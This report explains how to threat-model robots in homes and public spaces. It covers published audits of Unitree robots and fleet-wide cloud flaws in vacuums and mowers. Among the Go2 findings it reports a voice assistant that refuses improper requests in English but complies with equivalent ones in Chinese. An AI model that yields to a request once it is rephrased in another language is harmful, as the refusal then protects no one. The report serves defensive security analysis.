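# Secure-by-default autonomy: what a threat model for robots in homes and public spaces should assume

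## What a threat model is and how a home robot is put together

Robots that work in homes and public places are networked computers with motors. A robot vacuum maps the rooms it cleans and takes orders from a phone. A robot dog carries cameras, microphones and a radio link to its maker's servers, and the humanoids now coming onto the market also have hands. Anyone who can get data into such a machine may be able to change how it moves. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) audited one consumer robot dog, the Unitree Go2, and concluded that robots need "secure-by-default autonomy". They propose that designers of autonomous robots should expect adversarial surroundings, hostile networks, manipulation in any language and untrusted devices nearby, and should deliver robots that are protected without the owner having to change a setting. These four expectations are part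 of a threat model, the document in which engineers list what they are defending against. Whether they are the right ones depends partly on which robots people own and how makers build them.

### The robots and their numbers

This report covers robot vacuums and lawnmowers, robot dogs, humanoids, and the delivery and reception robots in restaurants, hotels and shopping centres. It excludes factory arms behind fences and self-driving cars.

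The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold worldwide in 2025, up 37% on the year before, and almost 250,000 professional service robots. Notimérica carried the figures in IFR's press release of 30 September, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of the professional machines, including both delivery robots and carriers that work only inside warehouses. Hospitality robots came second, most of them for guidance, information points and telepresence. IFR's *service robots see global growth boom*, which covers 2024 sales, gives more than 42,000 for this group and says they work in places such as front desks and shopping malls. Sales of full-size humanoids (above 140 cm) were only about 7,000 in 2025.

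These figures are sales from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. Owners keep a robot vacuum for years, so the number in use in homes is probably well above one year's sales, but these sources don't include a count.

According to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), machines for domestic tasks such as floor cleaning made up 97% of consumer robot sales in 2024, while the federation registered just 536 home-care robots. Robots strong enough to injure someone are still rare, so by number of units, a threat model for home robots is mostly a threat model for vacuums, which can film a household but can hardly injure anyone.

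### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what a designer wants to protect, from whom, what those adversaries can do, and which dangers the design does not address. A front-door lock has a threat model, though usually an unwritten one. The *assets* are the people and belongings in the house. The *adversaries* are burglars, and a useful description of them includes their capabilities, such as whether they only try the handle or have a crowbar and two minutes before a neighbour looks out. The doorway is a *trust boundary* because anyone who enters through it moves from the street, which the householder does not control, into the space that the lock protects. The *assumptions* are conditions that the lock depends on but cannot ensure, e.g. that the door frame is sound and that the neighbour with the spare key is honest. The *exclusions* are dangers that the householder knowingly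 leaves to other measures or to luck, such as a police battering ram or a dinner guest who steals the silver.

Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) used the same headings in *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, a draft for ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software. They meant its general part to apply to any robot built from separate software components. They group assets under privacy, integrity and availability. Sensor data must stay private, nobody without permission should command the motors, and the robot should respond within a reasonable time. Integrity also covers physical safety, so the robot must not harm its users or its environment. They also list six kinds of actor, including the ordinary user, the developer, the remote operator, the cloud service and another robot, and note whether each is close enough for the robot to harm. These actors are not necessarily adversaries,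 but an adversary can impersonate or take over any of them.

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides attackers by how much of the system they can see. Some know its whole internal design, some have partial access through its outer interfaces, and some can only feed it inputs and watch the result. A maker of consumer robots can hardly plan for the last group alone, because anyone can buy the robot and take it apart at leisure.

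Trust boundaries take more judgement to identify. *Case Studies*, from the robot security company Alias Robotics, defines one as any place where "various principals come together". A principal is a person, program or organisation that acts with its own authority. For a designer, it is more practical to define a trust boundary narrowly, as a point where data or commands pass from something the designer does not control into something the designer protects, and this is where checks belong.

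A threat model's assumptions and exclusions do the most to determine how much work a designer takes on. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has required its documents to discuss security for decades, and Rescorla and Korver (2003) explain how to approach that discussion in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. They use "threat model" to mean the capabilities that a designer assumes an attacker has. A threat model is used to identify the threats of concern and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Some threats have to be excluded because almost any system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. For the internet, Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, remove, change or forge messages on it. They also assume that the computers at either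 end have not been compromised, because protecting a conversation when one end is compromised is extraordinarily difficult.

Such choices do not stay settled, and Arkko and Farrell (2020) revisited that division of threats seventeen years later in *Internet Threat Model Evolution*. Engineers also make them informally all the time. In the robotics forum thread *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?*, one contributor said he secures the computers that run ROS and worries less about ROS itself because this fits his threat model. He also locks the outside doors of his house but not the inside ones. That exclusion is reasonable as long as the outside doors hold and everyone he lets in is honest.

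### From "bring me the cup" to a moving arm

The University of York's guidance on collaborative robots, *cobots threat modelling*, starts with a diagram of the system and covers adversaries later. Following one command from start to finish shows much the same thing as a diagram. Suppose the owner of a household humanoid says "bring me the cup". Makers divide the work between the robot and their servers differently, but the following chain is plausible.

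The microphone records the sound, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The command has already crossed a trust boundary, *room to microphone*, because the designer does not control who speaks near the robot. The same four words could come from a visitor or a television. If the owner instead types the request into the companion app, the maker's phone application for setting up and controlling the robot, it crosses *phone to robot*, or *phone to cloud* if the app sends it through the maker's servers. The maker wrote the app but does not control the phone or what else the owner has installed on it.

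The text then travels through the home router and across other companies' networks to the cloud service. At the *network to cloud* boundary, a message arrives with the identity of a particular robot and owner, and the service has to check both.

The cloud service then passes the text to a language model, along with the maker's standing instructions and perhaps a picture of the kitchen. This boundary, *outside text to model*, is awkward because the owner's words, the maker's instructions and any writing visible in the picture all reach the model as the same general kind of input. If the maker rents the model from another company, the command also passes between two organisations, each with its own staff and security.

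The model's reply is also text. Xing and colleagues write that language models in robots often produce structured output, in a format such as JSON, which other modules then carry out. For the cup, it might name an action, an object and a place. This output travels back over the internet, crossing *network to robot*, and reaches the planner, the program that breaks a task into steps such as driving to the table and closing the hand. The designer has good reason to treat *model to planner* as a boundary even where the maker runs both programs, because anyone who shaped the model's input also helped shape its output. The planner also needs the camera to find the cup, which adds the boundary *scene to camera*, since the maker doesn't control the objects in front of the lens.

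The planner now sends target positions or speeds to the motor controller, a small computer that works out how much current each motor should get. Although both parts sit inside the robot's shell, *planner to motor controller* is a trust boundary wherever the main computer runs software that the maker did not write, or wherever an intruder may have reached it. Developers assemble robot software from many components, some from third parties. In their draft, Moulard and colleagues advise that trusted components should not trust third-party ones, and that third-party components should not trust one another. They give the example of the file that records how far each joint may turn. Someone who broke into the robot's file system could remove those limits and destroy the robot.

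The last step is actuation, which turns a command into physical movement. The motor controller sends the motors only electric current, so the arm moves the same way regardless of who sent the command.

### The other channels

The spoken command involved only some of the robot's entry points. Huang and colleagues mapped the Go2 before testing it, and most of the entry points below appear on their map.

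During the first set-up, called provisioning, the companion app sends the robot the household's Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and the maker's service associates the robot with an owner. After that, most traffic goes over Wi-Fi. The Go2 also has a 4G mobile connection, so unplugging the home router would not necessarily disconnect it.

Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar help the robot decide where to go. The cameras also collect pictures of the household that somebody else may want. Engineers diagnose faults through debug ports, which are sockets or contacts on the circuit board. An unprotected debug port can give whoever holds the robot root access, meaning full control over its operating system.

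Moulard and colleagues point out that software updates need permission to read and write the robot's own files. A forged update could therefore replace nearly everything else stored on the robot. It could also reach a whole fleet, meaning all robots that share one maker's or operator's cloud service. Finally, there are remote human operators, who watch through the robot's cameras and steer it from elsewhere. According to Notimérica's copy of the IFR release, most current humanoid applications remain specialised and often require such operators. In a home, this gives a stranger authorised use of the robot's cameras and hands.

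There is some evidence that attackers get in where a robot's parts connect. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid security and sorted 39 known attacks into seven layers, from the mechanical body up to conversation with people. The attacks clustered at the interfaces between layers. The three researchers attribute this to how humanoids are built, not to what their colleagues like to study. A review of published papers cannot really settle that, because researchers tend to attack what they can reach, but an adversary can reach the interfaces too.

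### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety from security. *Safety* means that a robot does no harm through faults, such as a worn joint or a bug, while *security* means that adversaries do no harm through the robot or to it. A contributor to *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?* describes the two as opposite directions, with safety keeping the robot from harming people and surroundings, and security keeping people and surroundings from altering the robot's behaviour. If the humanoid crushes a hand because its force sensor failed, that is a safety failure, but the same injury is a security failure if someone caused it by altering a message to the motor controller.

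For most machines, separate departments can handle safety and security. When someone breaks into a laptop, its owner loses data or money. A factory arm can kill, but a fence keeps people away from it and a guarded site keeps strangers away from its controls. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured facilities, where anyone can walk up to them. The description also fits delivery robots and robot dogs. Without a fence, a digital break-in can lead directly to physical injury.

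Moulard and colleagues describe a robot that follows a person and speeds up as the distance between them grows. A third-party component estimates that distance. If the component is malicious, it can report that the person is very far away, and the robot will accelerate into someone standing close by, even though its motors and controller are working as designed. Because an attacker can choose the error and when it happens, an engineer can't assume that such large errors are rare or unlikely to occur just when someone is near, as they might when checking only for faults.

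The same draft lists accidents and attacks in one table and scores them on the same scale. Each threat gets one to three points for damage and for each of four other properties, such as how easily someone could exploit it. An attacker who intercepts and alters a message between components scores the maximum of 15, and so does a user who misconfigures the robot by mistake. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and there was little record to measure. Surve and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, although they considered the weaknesses real and already present in machines on sale.

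Safety and security can also conflict. A front door that needs a key from both sides makes it harder for a burglar to carry things out, but it can also trap the family in a fire. Similarly, anyone nearby should be able to press a robot's stop button for safety, but a burglar could then use it to stop a robot that is filming him.

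## The proposal and the argument for it

The Go2 is a mid-priced robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree sells for research, teaching, inspection and general use. Huang and colleagues chose it because it is common, affordable and open enough to examine closely. Earlier research on robots with language models had concentrated on the model, especially on jailbreaks, which are user inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Huang and colleagues examined the rest of the robot as well.

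### The audit of the Go2

They divided the robot and the services around it into three layers and examined each in turn. They recorded Bluetooth traffic during provisioning, intercepted network traffic, read the companion app's code, sent altered requests to the maker's cloud service and probed the robot's sockets. They report ten flaws.

Five are in what they call sensors and control modules, which include the radio links:

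1. Every Go2 and every copy of the app uses the same built-in encryption key.
2. The message with which the app introduces itself to the robot never changes.
3. Anyone who has the key can read the household's Wi-Fi password during provisioning.
4. The app cannot tell the maker's server from an impostor's.
5. The robot comes with a weak remote-login password and never makes the owner change it.

Four are in the core components, meaning the app, the main computers and the cloud service:

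6. The voice assistant refuses improper requests in English but goes along with equivalent ones in Chinese.
7. Other apps on the owner's phone can pass commands to the robot through Unitree's app.
8. A stranger can register as the owner of a new or reset robot.
9. A stranger can cancel the real owner's registration.

The last is at the external expansion interfaces:

10. Anyone who can plug into the robot can copy or replace its built-in software.

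Only one of the ten involves the language model, so Huang and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly behaved model could not make up for weak encryption, weak logins or an open debug port.

The audit has several limits. It is a preprint about one maker's product. It doesn't state the software version, the number of robots tested or whether anyone told Unitree before publication, so a Go2 owner cannot tell from it which flaws still apply. Its overview describes the fifth flaw as a fallback to outdated Wi-Fi encryption, but its table and detailed account describe a flaw in the login password. The only evidence for the language finding is one figure with example conversations, and the audit doesn't report how many requests the testers tried or how often the safeguards failed. It reports no injury, staged or real. It lists physical tests of the sensors and motors among its methods, but none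 of the ten flaws is in a camera, lidar or motor.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses, which makes the audit's overall result more credible. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes separate work, known as UniPwn, that found hard-coded keys and an easily bypassed login in the wireless set-up of several Unitree models, including the Go2. The UniPwn findings also cast some doubt on the audit's claim that all ten flaws were previously undocumented. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, described two more ways to run commands on Unitree robots, which he and a colleague found on a robot they had bought themselves. In August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covered two routes to root access on the company's G1 humanoid. Because all of these cases involve a single maker, they can't establish Huang and colleagues'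 claim that the weaknesses reflect problems shared across the industry.

### What the proposal leaves undefined

Huang and colleagues make the proposal in one sentence of a discussion of lessons learned. They ask designers to "assume" four things when writing a threat model: "adversarial environments, malicious network conditions, multi-language manipulation, and untrusted local devices". They call this a new paradigm but define neither secure-by-default autonomy nor any of the four terms.

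The sentence is incomplete as a threat model. It describes some of what an adversary can do, but not what the designer should protect, how much time and money the adversary has, or which dangers the designer may leave out. "Adversarial environments" is the vaguest of the four conditions. It could mean a pavement where passers-by interfere with the robot, a room with misleading signs on the walls, or the other three conditions taken together. None of the ten flaws involves what the robot sees, so they do not clarify which meaning is intended.

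The sentence also omits the maker's own cloud service, even though two of the flaws are in how that service registers owners. A designer could follow all four assumptions and still trust every command from the maker's servers.

A robot is "secure by default" if its protection works without the owner having to change a setting. A front door that locks itself when it closes is secure by default, but one with a bolt that the householder must remember to slide is not. On a robot, the equivalent of the bolt might be a camera PIN that stays off until the owner turns it on in a menu.

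*Secure by design* refers to how the maker built the product, in particular whether it considered attackers when choosing and connecting the parts. The Go2 has faults in both its design and its defaults. Its shared encryption key is a design fault, since no setting would give each robot its own key. Its login password is a fault of the default, because Unitree could have kept the same login system and given each robot a different password. A robot can also have a sound design and poor defaults, for instance if the maker builds a strong login system but ships it switched off.

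*Safe by default* means guarding against physical harm from any cause. A vacuum that moves slowly and stops when it hits something is safe by default, even if it streams video of the living room to a stranger. A humanoid robot with faultless encryption is secure but still unsafe if it falls on a toddler.

Huang and colleagues do not explain what "autonomy" adds. The most natural reading is that a robot acting by itself often has nobody watching it, so its protection cannot depend on someone noticing an odd command.

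### Two meanings of "assume"

Assuming an attack can mean expecting one, or it can mean making sure the robot stays safe if one happens. A designer can do the second without predicting an attack, just as a builder can fit a fire door without predicting a fire.

Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET makes two similar requests in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*. He wants designers to treat adversarial conditions as part of the threat model, not as an edge case, and to test for them before a robot goes into use. He also wants a robot to move into a safer state instead of acting when its camera and lidar disagree. The second request doesn't depend on predicting attacks, because the robot would respond the same way if fog or a dirty lens caused the disagreement.

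The audit's wording could mean that designers should expect attacks, or only that they should make sure an attack does little harm. Ten years without attacks would be evidence against the first reading but much weaker evidence against the second, where the main objection is cost. The second is easier to defend at present, because few real attacks on home robots are on record.

### The premises

Huang and colleagues do not set out their reasoning step by step, but a reasonable reconstruction would be:

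1. Strangers can reach the robot.
2. Someone who takes it over can hurt people.
3. A flaw in one layer can defeat the protections in the others.
4. Owners will not configure protection themselves.
5. So the design must start from the worst case.

There is plenty of evidence that strangers can reach home robots, including those not made by Unitree. In February 2026 the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he accidentally gained access to floor plans, live video and full remote control for about 6,700 vacuums around the world, and reported it to DJI. Another researcher, Andreas Makris, found he could take over Yarbo's robot lawnmowers remotely. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* puts the number affected at roughly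 6,000, and Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* at over 11,000. Yarbo confirmed the core technical findings.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a third case, in which a credential taken from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. He then monitored one region for a day and saw about 674,000 machines send the kind of reply associated with the command feature. This shows how many might have been exposed, but not that anyone attacked them.

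The same article reports the first analysis of a new database of publicly disclosed flaws from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. Of 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the owner. Databases like this contain only robots in which somebody found a flaw. Results were more mixed when two Korean agencies examined six popular robot vacuums and flagged three for weak protection, as ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking* reports. Strangers can therefore reach many home robots, though probably not all.

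These cases also confirm the gap in the audit's sentence. Janosik says that attackers rarely get in through the robot itself, preferring stolen passwords, cloud services and update channels, which let them influence many robots at once. The DJI and Shark flaws were both in what the makers' servers allowed.

Whether a takeover can hurt people depends on the robot. Makris demonstrated the danger with Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, who lay on the ground while a 200-pound (about 90 kg) Yarbo mower climbed onto his chest. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* reports that Makris was steering it from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away, and that Hollister was unharmed. An attacker could re-arm the mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), so bystanders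 could not rely on the button to protect them.

The Robotic Hacking Community judged that 81 of its robot records, just under a third, could have serious effects on physical safety. It stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of proven attacks. A robot vacuum can do little worse than frighten a family or film them undressed. So the premise holds for mowers and humanoids if "hurt" means injury, but for most home robots only if it includes harassment and loss of privacy. People should be protected from both kinds of harm, but this requires different designs, because a limit on motor force would not stop a camera from filming them.

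The Go2 gives good support to the claim that a flaw in one layer defeats the others. Its shared key protects the introduction message and the Wi-Fi password, so all three protections fail together. An intruder who logs in with the default password bypasses both the owner's account and the language model's safeguards. The G1 humanoid provides a worked example. Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that Laflamme combined a robot that accepted set-up messages from anyone nearby with a cloud service that gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned it. Together with some further bugs, these flaws gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

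But layers fail together only where one relies on another. If a separate safety controller limits the motors regardless of what the main computer commands, an intruder with root access still cannot exceed those limits. Makers have built some robots whose layers do fail together, but designers can avoid this. Defenders can also stop an attack that relies on a chain of flaws at several points. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He says it also released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the chain, though he had not checked that fix himself.

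The premise about owners has the weakest direct evidence. These cases don't show how many people change a default password or switch on a PIN when they can. There are signs that some do not. Recorded Future reports that anyone who found a Unitree Go1, an earlier robot dog, online could fully control it if the owner had kept the original login details.

In the best-known cases, though, owners could have done little. Yarbo's remote-access connection started automatically and could restart itself if someone stopped it, and Fox News says owners may have had no simple way to turn it off in the app. Shark's flaw was in the cloud, where only the company could fix it. It would be more accurate to say that owners often *cannot* configure protection. This version supports secure defaults at least as well, without assuming that owners are careless. It also shows that secure defaults are not enough,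 because a maker can ship every setting in its strictest position and still leave its servers open.

### Attacks outside research

The clearest recorded attacks on home robots took place in May 2024 (Digital Trends, *Hackers take control of robovacs and use them to yell slurs*), when strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in Minnesota, Los Angeles and El Paso. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the story, and Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* retells what happened to one owner, Daniel Swenson. He heard something like a broken radio signal from his vacuum, opened the app and saw that someone was using its camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon began to move again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his son. PC Gamer adds that the abuse ended only when he switched the vacuum off, and that he has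 kept it in the garage ever since.

On the same day, another vacuum chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. The El Paso case followed five days later. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that it is unclear how many machines the intruders reached.

The cause is partly in dispute. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services, according to the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor. That would make the owner's reused password the weak point. But the video feed also required a four-digit PIN, and Gizmodo reports that Ecovacs' servers never checked it. Researchers had told the company about this weakness in 2023. Both explanations may be correct if the intruder entered the account with a reused password and then reached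 the camera because the servers didn't check the PIN. In that case, the PIN would have protected the camera if the servers had enforced it.

The large cases of 2026 all came from researchers, except the DJI case, which came from an accident. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. VicOne, a security company, counted just over 20 public incidents and disclosures in 18 months for robots and similar machines, but this figure includes research findings as well as attacks. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* also describes a software flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, with no known attack reported to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* lists 34 published flaws in software from Open Robotics. Public attack code exists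 for 22 of them, but none is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

The small number of reported attacks could mean that few people want to attack robots, or that successful intruders keep quiet. Swenson learned of his intruder because the intruder shouted. Someone who only wanted to watch would have had good reason to stay silent, and the public record can't show how often that happens. Recorded Future calls the Ecovacs case an early indicator and thinks a major incident with robots is almost certain within ten years. It sells security intelligence, so its forecast deserves some caution.

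### Likelihood or the worst case

On the risk-based view, designers should put effort into preventing an attack in proportion to its likelihood multiplied by the harm it would do. Few attacks are known and most robots in homes are vacuums, so on this view most products need modest protection. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small. A maker has a limited budget, and if its engineers spend weeks on an exotic attack, they have less time for checking a PIN.

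On the worst-case view, designers should assume a capable attacker and make sure the result of an attack is tolerable, partly because nobody knows how likely an attack is. Past attacks are a poor indication of future risk when flaws are becoming easier to find. Azdoufal used AI tools when he came across the DJI vacuums, and in a test by the AI company Anthropic, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints. Repairs may also come too late. Only about half of the Robotic Hacking Community's robot records (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of those for AI software, although some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

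Averages also don't show whether attacks on a fleet would happen separately or all at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 6,000 mowers independently has a one-in-6,000 chance of being taken over in a given year. The maker should expect about one takeover. Now suppose instead that all the mowers share a password, and that there is a one-in-6,000 chance that someone uses it to take over every machine that year. The expected number is still one, but it now comes from a small chance of 6,000 simultaneous takeovers. A maker that looks only at the average would treat the two cases alike, but the mowers' owners and their neighbours probably would not.

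The worst-case view has no inherent limit on the threats a designer must consider. Without one, it would make a robot vacuum unaffordable and give the designer no reason to repair one flaw before another. The internet's engineers avoid this problem by ruling some threats out of scope.

The two views differ less on the known cases than they seem to. Checking a PIN on the server and giving each robot its own password cost little compared with the harm they prevent, so even a designer who weighs likelihood would do both. The views differ mainly on expensive measures, such as extra hardware to limit the motors. For these, the possible injury is a better guide than the short record of attacks, and it justifies spending far more on a 90-kilogram mower than on a vacuum. A workable version of the proposal would assume any attack that researchers have already carried out with ordinary equipment, and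 would base the maker's spending on defenses on the worst injury or intrusion that the particular robot could cause.

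## Hostile networks

A hostile network is one on which somebody can read, change, block or insert messages. Huang and colleagues ask designers to assume "malicious network conditions" but do not say who might create them. At least four adversaries could, and a protection that stops one may not stop another.

### Four adversaries

*Someone on the same Wi-Fi* could be a guest, a neighbour who knows the password, or a stranger who controls an infected laptop in the house. In a restaurant, it could be any customer. This person can contact the robot directly and try any service it offers to nearby computers. They can often also divert other devices' traffic through their own machine, which lets them block it and read or change any of it that isn't properly encrypted.

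*Someone between the robot and the cloud* controls equipment that the messages pass through, such as a router, a public hotspot or part of an internet provider's network. Rescorla and Korver assume this attacker for the internet as a whole. Encryption stops the attacker from reading or altering messages if each end checks the other's identity. It does not hide when the robot communicates or how much it sends, which can reveal when a vacuum is cleaning. It also does not stop the attacker from blocking the connection.

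*Someone inside the shared cloud service* may have broken in or may be an ordinary customer whose account or robot has more access than it should. Encryption doesn't stop this person, because the service decrypts the messages it receives. Depending on what the service allows, they can watch video from other people's homes, send commands that those people's robots accept as genuine, or lock the owners out.

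*The maker* can do all of this without breaking in, because it runs the cloud service and can replace the robot's software through an update. Few companies would name themselves as an adversary in their own threat model, but they can plan for a dishonest employee, a stolen administrator password or a government order, any of which could give somebody else the maker's powers.

The usual threat model for the internet leaves out the cloud intruder and the maker, and "malicious network conditions" suggests the same limit.

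### Five flaws in the Go2

The first five flaws on Huang and colleagues' list all involve a protection that works only while nobody hostile is listening or connected.

The Go2 encrypts its set-up messages with a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts them. All the robots share this key, so anyone who extracts it from the app can read and forge set-up messages for every one of them. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the key also works on another Unitree robot dog, the B2, and on the company's G1, H1 and R1 humanoids. If each robot had its own key, a person who extracted one could read and forge messages only for that robot.

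The next flaw is in the handshake, the exchange in which two devices verify each other's identity. Unitree's app always opens with the same message encrypted under the same key, so the encrypted message is identical for every robot and every connection. The robot requires no further proof, so anyone who has recorded the message can resend it and pass for the app. A sound handshake includes a challenge, in which the robot sends a random number and the app must return an answer that depends on both the number and a secret. An old recording then fails because the number has changed.

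Only the same key protects the household's Wi-Fi password during set-up, and Huang and colleagues write that a forged request can also retrieve the password from the robot. This flaw could do more harm to the rest of the household than to the robot, because the password lets a stranger onto the network that the family's laptops use. It undermines any design that treats the home Wi-Fi as trusted.

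The fourth flaw is in how Unitree's app checks certificates. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, which is a digital identity document signed by a recognised authority. The app should check the signature and also check that the certificate names the server it wanted. Otherwise, it may open an encrypted connection to an impostor. Huang and colleagues report that Unitree's app accepts any certificate. The code they describe skips the name check, which would be a serious failure on its own because anyone can get a genuine certificate for their own website. Someone between the phone and the cloud could then read and alter the messages that log the owner in and set up the control link.

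Because this flaw is in the phone app, the phone's network matters more than the robot's. An owner who checks on the robot from an airport relies on the airport's Wi-Fi being secure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 humanoid also skips certificate checks on some of its own connections, including one that can carry conversation transcripts.

The fifth flaw, the fixed login password, matters because every device on the same network, not just the owner's, can reach the Go2's remote login. Huang and colleagues write that an intruder who logs in could disable safety functions or replace the programs that control the robot. Because the Wi-Fi password is also exposed, a stranger outside the house may be able to join the network and then log in to the robot.

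In February 2026 Laflamme described a flaw in version 1.1.7 of the Go2's software that gave root access without a login, so a better password would not have been enough to protect the robot. The flaw was in the messaging system that the robot's components use to communicate. The designers had apparently treated anything that could send a message on that system as part of the robot.

### Other robots that trust the local network

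Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog from Ghost Robotics with its own internal Wi-Fi network. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, published in July 2026 by Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. Anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi could watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. With an altered copy of the app, an intruder could join the operator's session unnoticed, watch the video and partly interact with the robot. Someone on the local network could also disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix.

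INCIBE scores the flaws between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10, assuming the attacker is already on a network close to the robot. A strong Wi-Fi password would therefore keep many people out, but INCIBE does not discuss how well Ghost Robotics protects that network. An earlier Vision 60 flaw scored 9.8. In that case, ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) notes that operators can connect to the robot over a mobile network as well as Wi-Fi, so an attacker may not always have to be nearby.

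Proper encryption would stop an impostor from taking over the Vision 60's controls, but it would not prevent jamming of the radio link, so designers also have to decide what a robot should do when it loses contact with its operator.

Home robots have had comparable weaknesses. A US government advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, describes flaws in Ecovacs vacuums, lawnmowers and other robots. In some cases, an attacker within Bluetooth range or with suitable network access could combine several of these flaws to take complete control of a robot.

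### From one robot to the whole fleet

In the largest cases, researchers did not need to join anyone's Wi-Fi.

Each Shark vacuum identifies itself to the company's cloud service with a certificate. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the service to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. Shark's rules let anyone with one vacuum's certificate use the inboxes of all the others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The researcher who discovered the flaw, known as tokay0, used it to obtain a live picture from the camera of a second vacuum he owned. The flaw also exposed stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

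Of the 1,517,605 vacuums whose serial numbers a man saw, roughly 674,000 (44%) replied when he monitored one region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a penetration tester who calls the flaw an "authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication checks who someone is, and authorisation determines what they may do. Shark's service accepted a genuine certificate and then gave whoever held it access to other people's vacuums. Even perfect encryption between the vacuum and the cloud would not have prevented this.

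SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw on 20 July 2026 by changing the rules on its own servers, without updating any vacuums. The fix came more than four months after tokay0 says he reported the flaw and about a week after he made it public. Until then, owners who knew about the problem could only disconnect their vacuums.

The DJI Romo vacuums that Azdoufal reached by accident had the same kind of flaw. According to the privacy association IAPP, DJI's service treated the access token from his one vacuum as valid for roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries. A token is data that proves a device has already logged in. Other press accounts give a slightly lower number of vacuums. He could listen through their microphones, and he watched a journalist's vacuum clean the journalist's living room. Tom's Hardware reports that DJI fixed the flaw within weeks and later paid him $30,000, which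 leaves little doubt that the flaw was real.

In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier remarks only that people already knew household internet devices were horribly insecure. Neither the Shark nor the Romo flaws depended on the device being a robot, though the wheels let an intruder choose where to point the camera.

The third fleet is made up of Hookii Neomow robot lawnmowers. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of this model. Every mower used the same built-in login for the manufacturer's message server, and the server's administrator account still had its default password. Starting from one mower, the testers listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could command any of them, though they do not report moving anyone else's. The fleet is much smaller than Shark's, but the mowers have blades that could injure people.

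The tests found 38 flaws in the three products, 16 of them critical. An AI agent did most of the analysis, starting with only each product's name and access to the robot, while people guided it and intervened when it reached the makers' cloud servers. The window cleaner fetched software updates over an unencrypted connection and accepted them without checking their origin, so someone between the robot and the update server could have substituted different software. IOActive and its partner Alias Robotics both sell security services, and they chose the three products themselves, so the results don't measure how common such flaws are across the industry. They show that an attacker may no longer need years of experience with robots to find such flaws.

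Unitree's cloud service no longer gives out the secret keys of other people's G1 robots. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, points out that an attacker who obtained a key before Unitree fixed this could still use it.

### What the maker can receive

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues monitored the G1's internet traffic in September 2025. The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting. Every 300 seconds it sent a report on its battery, joints, computer and running software services. If the connections were interrupted, it restored them within seconds. It did not notify the owner or ask for consent.

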